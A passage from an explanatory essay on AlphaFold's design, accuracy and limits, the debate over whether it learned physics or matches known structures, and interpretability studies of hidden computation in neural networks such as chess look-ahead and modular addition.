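AlphaFold then feeds its output back into the network and runs it again, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. They trained an extra structure module for each Evoformer block to see how the prediction changed over four rounds, giving 192 intermediate structures. For LmrP, a protein with 408 residues, the network found the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the pieces through almost the whole network, even though ORF8 has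 only 106 residues. (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that three later predictors also work in stages, relying first on information about the sequence and then on the pair table.)

AlphaFold uses a conventional force field only at the end, in a short calculation that shifts the atoms slightly to fix impossible bond lengths and overlaps. This step does not make the prediction more accurate by the usual measures.

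### Training, and what the designers built in

AlphaFold learned from structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by 30 April 2018. For each example, the training program lines up one predicted residue with its real counterpart, measures how far all the atoms are from their correct places, and repeats this for every other residue. Comparing only the distances between atoms wouldn't distinguish a structure from its mirror image, because both have the same internal distances. The program also hides parts of the alignment and trains the network to fill them in, which helps the network learn which mutations tend to occur together.

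Far more protein sequences were known than structures, so Jumper and colleagues also trained on the network's own predictions. A first version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and they kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from known structures. AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own output, but only after a search had improved its moves. AlphaFold had no such search, but the new network had to reproduce the predictions from cropped proteins and alignments with fewer sequences, and this harder task made it considerably more accurate.

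Training one network took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. The trained network could then predict the structure of a 384-residue protein in about a minute on one graphics processor, and that of a 2,500-residue protein in about two hours. This is amortised inference on a large scale, though each new protein still requires a database search, which these times exclude.

AlphaFold didn't learn everything from examples. Its designers supplied a good deal of geometry and some chemistry.

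| | What the designers supplied | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | An alignment from standard search programs | Which patterns of mutation point to a contact |
| Geometry | Rigid backbone triangles, updates on triples of residues, and calculations that don't depend on which way the protein faces | Where each residue goes and how it turns |
| Chemistry | The makeup of each amino acid, and a penalty for impossible bonds late in training | How side chains pack together and where hydrogen bonds form |
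| Surroundings | Nothing about metal ions or other molecules | Shapes that leave room for them |

Hydrogen bonds are weak attractions that help hold a protein's helices and sheets together. Older prediction programs often scored them with a special formula, but AlphaFold forms them correctly without one. In one test protein, AlphaFold accurately placed the side chains around a zinc ion, although it doesn't predict the ion itself. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold produces the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, where proteins like this one usually include their zinc.

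### Accuracy and confidence

Researchers test structure prediction in a contest called CASP, which has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved or are about to solve but haven't published. The contestants get only the proteins' sequences, and independent assessors compare the contestants' predictions with the experimental structures.

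At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms on 87 domains (parts of proteins that fold as units), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Over all atoms, the median errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. To calculate these errors, the researchers laid the prediction over the real structure, squared the distance between each pair of matching atoms, averaged the squares and took the square root. They left out the worst 5% of residues so that a badly placed loose end wouldn't dominate the result.

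AlphaFold was also accurate outside the CASP contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close match among the training structures. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. This is larger than the error at CASP, but it covers whole chains, where a small mistake in the angle between two domains can put many atoms out of place.

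AlphaFold became much less accurate when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, adjusted for near-duplicates. Beyond about 100, more sequences helped only a little. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment mainly to find the rough shape and can refine the details without it.

AlphaFold's developers also reran it on the CASP14 proteins without some of the databases. They scored the results by GDT, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages the shares of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. The mean score fell by 0.4 points without the large custom database, by 0.7 without a second one containing sequences from environmental samples, and by 6.1 without either. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. An average can therefore hide a severe failure on a protein with few known relatives, just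 as KataGo's excellent record hid its weakness against rings of stones.

AlphaFold gives some warning of such failures through a confidence score called pLDDT, short for "predicted lDDT". The lDDT score measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the distances from each residue to its neighbours match those in the real structure. During training, a small part of the network learns to predict this score for every residue. A user can then see, for example, that the core of a protein is probably right while a loop on the surface may be wrong.

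On 10,795 recent chains, the average relation between predicted and actual scores was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17.

A chain with a predicted score of 90 would therefore have an actual score of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so individual chains can differ noticeably from this average. The pLDDT score is still a better guide than the feelings of certainty that Kahneman and Klein warned about, because the network learned it by comparing its predictions with real structures. Researchers have also checked it on proteins that weren't in the training data. Five separately trained networks each predict a structure, and AlphaFold keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

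AlphaFold 2 also does badly on chains that get their shape mostly from contact with different proteins, because it takes only one chain at a time as input.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) addressed this by predicting the structures of several molecules together. Besides proteins, AlphaFold 3 can handle DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs, so its design couldn't depend on the geometry of amino acids.

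The new version relies less on the alignment. *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* describes how a small module of four blocks processes the alignment, and then the Pairformer, a simpler replacement for the Evoformer, does most of the processing. The Pairformer operates mainly on the pair table.

The structure module changed more radically, as *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains. AlphaFold 3 replaces the rigid triangles and side-chain angles with diffusion, a method also common in image generators. During training, the program shifts the atoms of a known structure by random amounts, and the network learns to move them back. To make a prediction, the network starts with atoms in random positions and removes the disorder over many steps, using the information from the pair table. These steps don't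 simulate folding either, because a real protein never starts as a cloud of separate atoms.

This design makes AlphaFold 3 more general, but it drops the terms that penalised bad chemistry in AlphaFold 2, which gave some protection against impossible structures. Carlos Outeiral complains in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026) that AlphaFold 3 sometimes places atoms on top of each other and tends to reproduce structures from its training data. The overlaps may result from dropping those terms.

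AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 perform similarly on single proteins. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) compared them at CASP16 in 2024 and found the same median score. AlphaFold 3 had a better average because it failed less often. It beat AlphaFold 2 by more than 10 GDT points on seven targets, three of which were viral proteins. Viral proteins evolve quickly and often have few recognisable relatives, so AlphaFold 3's weaker dependence on alignments may have helped.

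### Structure prediction in late 2026

Predictions of single proteins have little room left to improve. At CASP16, the best prediction for a typical target scored above 90 on GDT, almost the same as in 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions now match experiments as closely as the experiments' own errors allow. On three targets, the predictions pointed to possible mistakes in the experimental structures. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved" because every target had at least one prediction with the right overall fold.

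Other problems remain much harder.

| Target | Result at CASP16 | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large proteins | 18 of the 21 units whose best score was below 90 came from proteins with at least 500 residues | More parts to arrange |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | The most successful group still did poorly on three of eight | No shared evolution between the two molecules |
| RNA | Almost all predictions were poor without a template, and neural networks did no better than older methods | Few known RNA structures to learn from |
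| Proteins with several shapes | Usually poor without a template | Possibly because training rewards one typical structure |
| Drug-like molecules attached to proteins | Better than older methods, but often short of experimental accuracy | Little data on similar pairs |

Antibodies show most clearly what AlphaFold loses without evolutionary evidence. Two proteins that have worked together for millions of years accumulate matching mutations where they touch. But an antibody may be only weeks old, because the immune system makes it in response to an infection, so an alignment of related antibodies gives little information about where a particular one attaches to a virus. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes working around this by generating a very large number of candidates or by relying less on the alignment, as AlphaFold 3 does.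 Because a single quick prediction wasn't reliable enough, the most successful group at CASP16 used search, combining many AlphaFold predictions with an older, physics-based program that fits molecules together.

The organisers of the next contest, CASP17, chose their targets with these weaknesses in mind. They put more emphasis on immune complexes, RNA and DNA, drug-like molecules, proteins with several shapes, and proteins with few relatives. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes a "performance plateau" after the large gains of 2020 and 2022.

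A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes and immune complexes. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report that the team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel, evaluates the candidate structures and picks the best. They give the team's ranks but not its accuracy, so these results don't show whether the plateau has ended. The winning method suggests that search still adds something to the prediction of any one network.

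ESMFold2, one of several newer systems that compete with AlphaFold 3, builds on a language model trained on billions of protein sequences. The research institute Biohub released it in May 2026. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that it outperforms AlphaFold 3 on interacting proteins, including antibodies with their targets. Biohub used it to predict 1.1 billion structures, compared with just over 200 million in AlphaFold's database. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist who worked on AlphaFold 2, wonders how well it handles proteins very different from known ones, because his group found that the first ESMFold wasn't especially good at them. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, also considers ESMFold2 faster and apparently better than AlphaFold 3, particularly for judging whether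 a newly designed protein will attach to its target.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun off from Google DeepMind, has a proprietary system called IsoDDE. Outeiral accepts that it does better on some of the hardest cases, but thinks it is closer to an "AlphaFold 3.5" than to another advance as large as AlphaFold 2. In November 2026 the start-up SimpleX released Tetra-1, a language model that alternates between reasoning in writing and generating structures. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026) reports that Tetra-1 beat both AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE in tests on proteins with no known relatives and on complexes of several molecules.

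Large structures have become easier to predict. AlphaFold 2 could handle proteins of up to about 1,300 amino acids on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (September 2026) described how an internal Claude model had rewritten the code of more than 30 open biology models, making them about four times as fast on average. The new code can also run on a single server to predict the structures of systems with more than 10,000 parts, counting amino acids, the units of DNA and RNA, and the atoms of small molecules.

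General AI agents can now attempt to predict a protein's shape without a specialised predictor. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents the sequences from CASP16 and a fixed amount of time. The agents could write any program but couldn't use other neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, reached a mean GDT of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without them. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 when a similar structure was available to copy from, but scored less than half as well when a search found none.

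Even the lower score doesn't show that an agent can derive a structure from general principles. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) found that Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied bacterial proteins better than every open protein language model tested, which suggests that it has learned from a great many sequences. The agents also had trouble recognising their better answers. When Zheng and colleagues used a conventional force field and Rosetta, a widely used program for scoring protein structures, to choose between two attempts by the same agent, the results were barely better than chance.

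## Whether AlphaFold has intuition, has learned physics or compares with known proteins

Researchers disagree about what AlphaFold learned in training. Some call it intuition, some think AlphaFold implicitly learned physics and chemistry, and others think it mainly compares a new protein with known structures and evolutionary records.

The talk of intuition goes back to Foldit, an online protein-folding game. In IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google’s AI pioneer* (2021), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls that the players seemed to have "trained their intuition and their pattern-matching capabilities". They found shapes that brute-force computing at the time could not, which suggested to him that AI might learn the same skill. Kohli, who set up DeepMind's science programme, also credits intuition for AlphaFold in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026).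 He defines "machine intuition" as "a powerful, learned strategy for navigating immense complexity". This definition is broader than the usual one, since it would also cover a program that searches step by step.

Hassabis has also said that AlphaFold learned physics. In the Scientific American interview *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he said that AlphaFold 2 was "learning something implicit about the structure of chemistry and physics" from known structures. When the interviewer suggested that AI seemed to be learning actual rules about nature, he replied that it was "almost learning about it in an intuitive sense". He therefore uses intuition to describe how AlphaFold knows the physics it has learned.

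*Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* proposes that AlphaFold uses "sophisticated pattern recognition" instead. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) suspect that AlphaFold relies heavily on memorised structures. They compare this to threading, an older method that fits a new sequence onto known structures and keeps the best match.

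These descriptions lead to different expectations for unfamiliar proteins.

| Description | A protein unlike the training examples | A familiar protein with key residues changed |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Good if the usual cues still hold, otherwise poor and perhaps overconfident | Depends on which cues the network learned |
| Implicit physics | Good, because the same forces act in every protein | The shape or the confidence changes in line with the physical effect |
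| Comparison with known proteins | Good only if relatives or similar structures exist | Little change, as long as the same relatives still match |

The idea that AlphaFold has intuition leads to the vaguest predictions of the three, because "intuition" describes how a skill arises rather than what was learned. Most of the experiments therefore test whether AlphaFold has learned physics or compares new proteins with known ones.

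### Ranking shapes without an alignment

The best evidence that AlphaFold has learned physics comes from *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022). A protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy. Older programs such as Rosetta calculate the energy with a hand-written formula and search for the lowest value. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold has learned its own energy function and needs the alignment only to find roughly where the lowest energy lies. By "energy" they mean a score that is best near the real structure and roughly tracks how likely the sequence is to take a given shape, not a literal physical energy.

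To test this, they gave AlphaFold a sequence with no alignment, and put a candidate structure, called a decoy, in the place where it normally receives a template. They blanked out the decoy's amino acid letters and removed most of its side-chain atoms, so that the shape wouldn't reveal which sequence it came from. They then scored each decoy by

pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output).

The TM-score compares two structures on a scale from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 usually means that they share the same overall fold. pTM is AlphaFold's prediction of this score for its own output. The last factor lowers the result when AlphaFold replaces the decoy with another shape. If pLDDT is 0.9 (on a scale of 0 to 1) and pTM is 0.8, the result is 0.68 for a decoy that AlphaFold keeps almost unchanged (TM-score 0.95) and 0.36 for one that it largely replaces (TM-score 0.5).

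Roney and Ovchinnikov ranked thousands of decoys for each of 133 proteins.

| Method | Average rank correlation with the decoys' true quality | Average TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built for this task | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta's energy formula | 0.760 | 0.901 |

AlphaFold could identify good structures that it couldn't produce. Its average TM-score was only 0.408 when it predicted the same proteins without an alignment or a decoy.

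AlphaFold may have seen many of these 133 proteins in training, so Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on proteins from CASP14, a contest held after AlphaFold's training data ended. For each protein, the task was to choose the best of 150 structures that other programs had submitted. AlphaFold's score did significantly better than every method entered in the contest.

They also used the score to search for better structures. One copy of AlphaFold generated structures, a second copy scored them, and a program adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. This improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 on 50 of 123 proteins, though the search sometimes got stuck on a bad structure.

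AlphaFold can therefore score how well a sequence suits a shape without any evolutionary evidence about that protein. But new proteins often have familiar folds, and a network could do well on this test by learning which arrangements of residues are common in real structures. The experiment doesn't show whether AlphaFold learned those arrangements or a general law of energy.

### Chemistry and geometry inside the network

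Lu and colleagues looked for chemistry inside three protein structure predictors. OpenFold is an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, Boltz-1 resembles AlphaFold 3, and ESMFold uses a protein language model instead of an alignment. The researchers calculated the difference between each network's average internal numbers for positively charged residues and for negatively charged ones. They could then add this difference to the numbers for one part of a chain and subtract it from those for another, which made the network treat the two parts as oppositely charged without any change to the sequence.

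When they did this to two neighbouring helices, the helices moved closer together and sometimes turned into a hairpin, two strands lying side by side. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart. Stronger changes had larger effects, and random changes of the same size had weaker effects. Lu and colleagues also altered the signal for hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water. The side of a helix that had faced away from the water then became 24 to 43 percentage points more exposed, depending on the model.

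All three networks therefore use charge, and in the right direction. They could still have learned this statistically, because opposite charges often sit next to each other in real structures, and a network could learn that association without representing a force. *AI for Biologists* (2026) makes this distinction for protein language models, which it says group residues by charge and predict which ones touch but don't represent the forces that drive folding.

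The evidence for learned geometry is stronger. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Structure, Not Sequence* that ESMFold's language model already supplies most of the information about individual residues, while the later blocks work out relations between them. Adding features from those blocks improved the detection of touching residues by 0.318 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is hard to explain if the network just retrieves a stored structure.

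In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenFold's triangle updates make its distances more consistent. For 552 proteins that OpenFold predicts well, they estimated distances from the pair table after each of the 48 blocks and rebuilt rough structures from those distances. By the ninth block, the rebuilt structures had roughly the right fold on average. Violations of the triangle rule peaked around blocks 6 to 10, fell until about block 20, rose to another peak after block 30 and then fell again. At every block, the violations were still much smaller than when Khire and colleagues scattered errors of the same size at random.

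The fold appears early, which fits the idea that the network recognises a fold and then refines it. Khire and colleagues point out that the network could do this and also have learned an energy function.

### Folding routes and proteins with two shapes

If AlphaFold had fully learned the physics of folding, the successive shapes it produces while making a prediction might resemble the stages of real folding. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested this on 170 proteins with known folding behaviour. Ninety of them fold in a single step and 80 pause at intermediate shapes. The researchers tried to tell the two groups apart using the successive shapes from seven prediction programs, and DeepMind supplied AlphaFold 2's shapes for the same proteins.

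RoseTTAFold, the best of the seven programs, and AlphaFold 2 each got about 61% right, while a formula that used only the length of the chain got 66%. For some proteins that pause while folding, laboratory data show which parts have formed by that point. Only one of the seven programs predicted those parts better than chance, and AlphaFold 2 matched the data poorly on seven of nine proteins. Even for the best programs, including AlphaFold 2, roughly a third of the intermediate shapes had too many overlapping atoms.

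These results are only weak evidence against a learned energy function, because a predictor could identify the structure with the lowest energy without modelling how the protein folds into it. Outeiral and colleagues suggest that the predictors may capture the energy minimum around the final structure but miss the other minima.

Proteins with two stable shapes are a test of that suggestion. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, studied 92 proteins that switch between two folds. Both structures of each protein were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. They generated more than 280,000 predictions using several versions of AlphaFold and two methods that vary the alignment to get more diverse results, and found both folds for only 32 of the proteins. AlphaFold 3 found both for seven. They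 also generated a similar number of predictions for seven proteins from outside the training data and succeeded on one.

Chakravarty and colleagues then applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking approach to the two real structures of each protein. It ranked the lower-energy structure first 50% of the time, no better than chance. The two structures are probably close in energy, so ranking them is much harder than telling a good structure from a bad decoy. But a score that tracked real energies should still do better than chance.

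AlphaFold 2's predictions for the bacterial protein RfaH are a clear sign of memorisation. One end of RfaH forms helices when the protein is inactive and sheets when it is active. In the laboratory, that end forms sheets when separated from the rest of the protein. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of this end alone, with no alignment, and it predicted helices in all 25 attempts. The helices match a structure that was probably in its training data.

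The human protein BCCIPα shares 80% of its sequence with another protein, BCCIPβ, but has a completely different shape when attached to its partner. AlphaFold predicts BCCIPβ's shape for it, even with the partner included. This is the mistake one would expect from a system that compares proteins with known relatives. (BCCIPα may take that shape when it is alone, because nobody had determined its structure without the partner.)

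Better sampling might recover some of the missing shapes. Chakravarty and colleagues mention a later method, AFSample2, that found the missing fold of one of their seven unfamiliar proteins. Schafer and Porter (2025) followed up with CFold, which has AlphaFold 2's design but learned from fewer structures. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, they attribute some of AlphaFold's successes with switched folds to its training set.

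### Damaged binding sites and mutated proteins

A more direct test is to change a familiar protein so that its physics and its family history lead to different predictions. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) did this with AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, four programs that predict the structure of a protein together with its ligand, the small molecule that attaches to it.

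The main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Masters and colleagues changed all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP. In one version they replaced them with glycine, which has almost no side chain, and in another with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water. In a third, they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the binding pocket.

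| Version of CDK2 | Share of time bound in the simulation | What the four programs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | ATP in the correct place |
| All 11 residues changed to glycine | 42% | ATP in much the same place |
| All 11 changed to phenylalanine | 0% | ATP still in or near the pocket, entirely inside it in two programs |
| All 11 changed to dissimilar residues | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

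The other two results are clearly mistakes, but the glycine result isn't clearly one, since the simulation also had ATP bound much of the time. In several of the predictions, atoms of the protein and the ligand even overlapped.

CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the programs behaved the same way on a MEK1 complex that wasn't. Masters and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in place after each kind of damage.

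Masters and colleagues think the errors come largely from the inputs. Changing a few residues hardly affects a database search, so the program still receives the same related sequences and templates, which indicate a working binding site.

The programs did respond to some physical changes. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose, which should eventually stop it from binding to its enzyme. In their simulation, glucose was bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually as methyl groups were added, while Boltz-1 kept it near the site throughout. Chai-1 ejected it after the first group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response, although glucose was still bound most of the time at that point in their simulation. They also replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positively charged groups, which the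 pocket should repel. At the highest charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out, but the other two programs barely reacted.

Other work on ligands and binding also favours the view that these models compare with known examples. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data, however success is measured. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,766 newly designed proteins tested in the laboratory. Physics-based scores helped to identify the ones that bind their targets, even alongside the predictors' confidence scores, which implies that the confidence scores did not already reflect all the relevant physics.

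Feldman and colleagues extended this kind of test to whole proteins. They took 200 proteins and changed 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% of the residues, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage. With 40% changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold on average for single-chain proteins, and in over 40% of cases for proteins with several chains. Its confidence also fell slowly, averaging 0.62 with 20% changed, which is above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction.

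Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with AlphaFold's prediction for the original protein, since nobody had determined the real structures of the mutants. Some mutants might have kept their fold, and others might not fold at all. AlphaFold always outputs a structure, so the only signs that a protein won't fold are low confidence or a disordered shape. The high confidence is therefore more worrying than the unchanged fold.

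ESMFold's predictions changed much more between 20% and 40%. For one protein with 40% of its residues changed, the TM-score between the original and the new prediction was 0.753 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.293 for ESMFold. ESMFold doesn't use an alignment, so the difference fits Masters and colleagues' explanation, though the two systems also differ in other ways. ESMFold's greater sensitivity doesn't mean that its new shapes are right.

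Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 kept to the original fold just as firmly for proteins with no close relative in its training data. This is evidence against a simple version of the comparison explanation, because AlphaFold 3 can't have been copying a close relative's structure in those cases. The proteins may still have had familiar folds, however.

*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) finds that AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 also have limited accuracy in predicting how a single mutation deforms a protein, particularly when the effect is strong.

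### How a score can work near known structures and fail elsewhere

A simple calculation shows how AlphaFold could rank decoys well and still put atoms on top of each other. A standard formula for the energy of two atoms that aren't bonded together is

E(r) = (a/r)¹² − 2(a/r)⁶,

where r is the distance between them and a is the distance at which the energy is lowest. Suppose a program learns only from pairs of atoms very close to this distance. It could fit them almost perfectly with a much simpler curve:

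Q(r) = 36(r/a − 1)² − 1.

| Distance between the atoms | Standard formula, E | Simple curve, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02a | −0.987 | −0.986 |
| 0.5a | 3,968 | 8 |
| 2a | −0.03 | 35 |

Near the best distance, the simple curve almost matches the real energy. At half that distance, the atoms overlap badly and the curve underestimates the energy by a factor of about 500. At twice the best distance, the curve gives a large penalty, although the real energy is close to zero.

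AlphaFold's learned function is far more complicated than this curve, but its training data has a similar gap. Real structures contain few badly overlapping atoms, so they give the network little information about how bad an overlap is. The curve also has only one valley. A network trained mostly on one structure per protein may likewise learn a good score around that structure and miss a second stable shape.

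In natural proteins, the evolutionary evidence in the alignment and the physical forces usually favour the same structure, so training rarely penalises a network for relying on the alignment alone. Masters and colleagues created cases where the two conflicted, and the programs' predictions mostly matched the evolutionary evidence. Roney and Ovchinnikov had removed the alignment, so the network could use only the fit between sequence and shape. Both results can therefore be true of the same system.

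### What is left of each description

The idea that AlphaFold has learned physics is partly right. AlphaFold can score how well a sequence suits a shape, and closely related networks respond sensibly to charge and hydrophobicity. But these models don't seem to have learned a general energy function, which should do better than chance on proteins with two folds and shouldn't leave ATP in a pocket full of bulky side chains.

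Comparison with known proteins explains more of the failures, including RfaH's helices, the shape BCCIPα was given from another protein, and the ligands that stay in disrupted binding pockets. The networks calculate relations between residues, and AlphaFold can rank unfamiliar decoys without an alignment, so comparison need not mean looking up a stored protein. The networks seem to have learned regularities that apply across many proteins, including some that reflect real chemistry.

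"Intuition" fairly describes how AlphaFold acquired its skill and when it can be trusted. AlphaFold does well where its cues are reliable and can be confidently wrong where they aren't, as Kahneman and Klein found with human experts. But calling its skill intuition leaves open whether those cues come from physics or from similarity to known proteins.

Lu and colleagues suggest a test using proteins that change shape with acidity, such as one on the surface of the influenza virus. Researchers could alter a predictor's internal charge signal for the residues that influence the change, then compare the resulting shapes with laboratory measurements.

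## Whether an answer given at once was reached without steps

A network that answers in one forward pass can still compute intermediate results without writing them out, as a person does when multiplying 17 by 24 mentally. Researchers can check for these hidden steps by changing a signal inside the network and watching how its output responds. Lu and colleagues did this with a protein predictor, altering its charge signal to see how the predicted shape changed.

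A forward pass can include hidden steps because the layers run in order, each using the output of the one before. An early layer could identify the state that a city is in, and a later layer could find that state's capital. But the network might instead have learned a direct link between the city and the capital, and the answer would be the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers have to look inside the network or ask questions for which it can't have learned a direct link.

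### Looking inside a network

Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers can record all of them, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

The simplest method is probing. Researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as the move a chess player should make next turn. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it.

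Researchers test whether an answer depends on information at a particular place in a network by changing the activations there while the network is running and seeing whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they replace those activations with ones from the same place during a different problem. For example, when a language model is completing "226 − 68 =", a researcher can insert the activations from when it was completing "21 + 17 =". If 158 then becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the answer depends on information at that place. A cruder version, ablation, sets an activation to zero or to its average value.

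Circuit tracing maps how the parts of a network influence one another. Single units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. The substitute has 30 million units called features, many of which stand for a single idea, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer. The substitute only approximates the real model, so they tested each map by changing the same features in the original.

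Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. The examples show that certain hidden steps exist in this model, but not how common they are.

### Hidden derivations

In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered Austin, and the map showed two steps. The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

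That last result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The two-step route is a short derivation, although checking it requires special tools. The map also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was recalling the answer and deriving it at the same time.

Look-ahead in chess is a more demanding case. A recent chess network finds the first move of many forced mates in one pass. It could do this by recognising typical patterns or by working out what happens next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero without its external search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could study it square by square. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network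 solved and a weaker version didn't, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives mate on h4. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that altered the best move but barely affected the weaker network's choice. They then patched activations from the changed position into the network's run on the original, one square at a time. Patching h4 had the largest effect in the middle layers, although no piece would land there until White's second move, while patching g6 had the largest effect in the late layers.

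The pattern held across the whole set of puzzles. In the tenth layer, patching the square of the player's second move would typically lower a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%, while patching the most influential of the unrelated squares would lower it only to about 37%. The researchers also found a connection that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million such numbers, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect large enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A simple probe could also identify the player's best second move with 92% accuracy.

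The network therefore uses information about a future move to choose its present one, at least in hard puzzles that it solves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but that this varies a great deal between positions. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), preferences learned in training can override look-ahead, so the network can find the right line and still play a different move.

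### An unfamiliar algorithm

A network can also follow exact steps that no person would think of using. A clear example comes from modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

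The researchers found that the network had learned to add by rotating. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, then combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

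Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle for one hour. A matching rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

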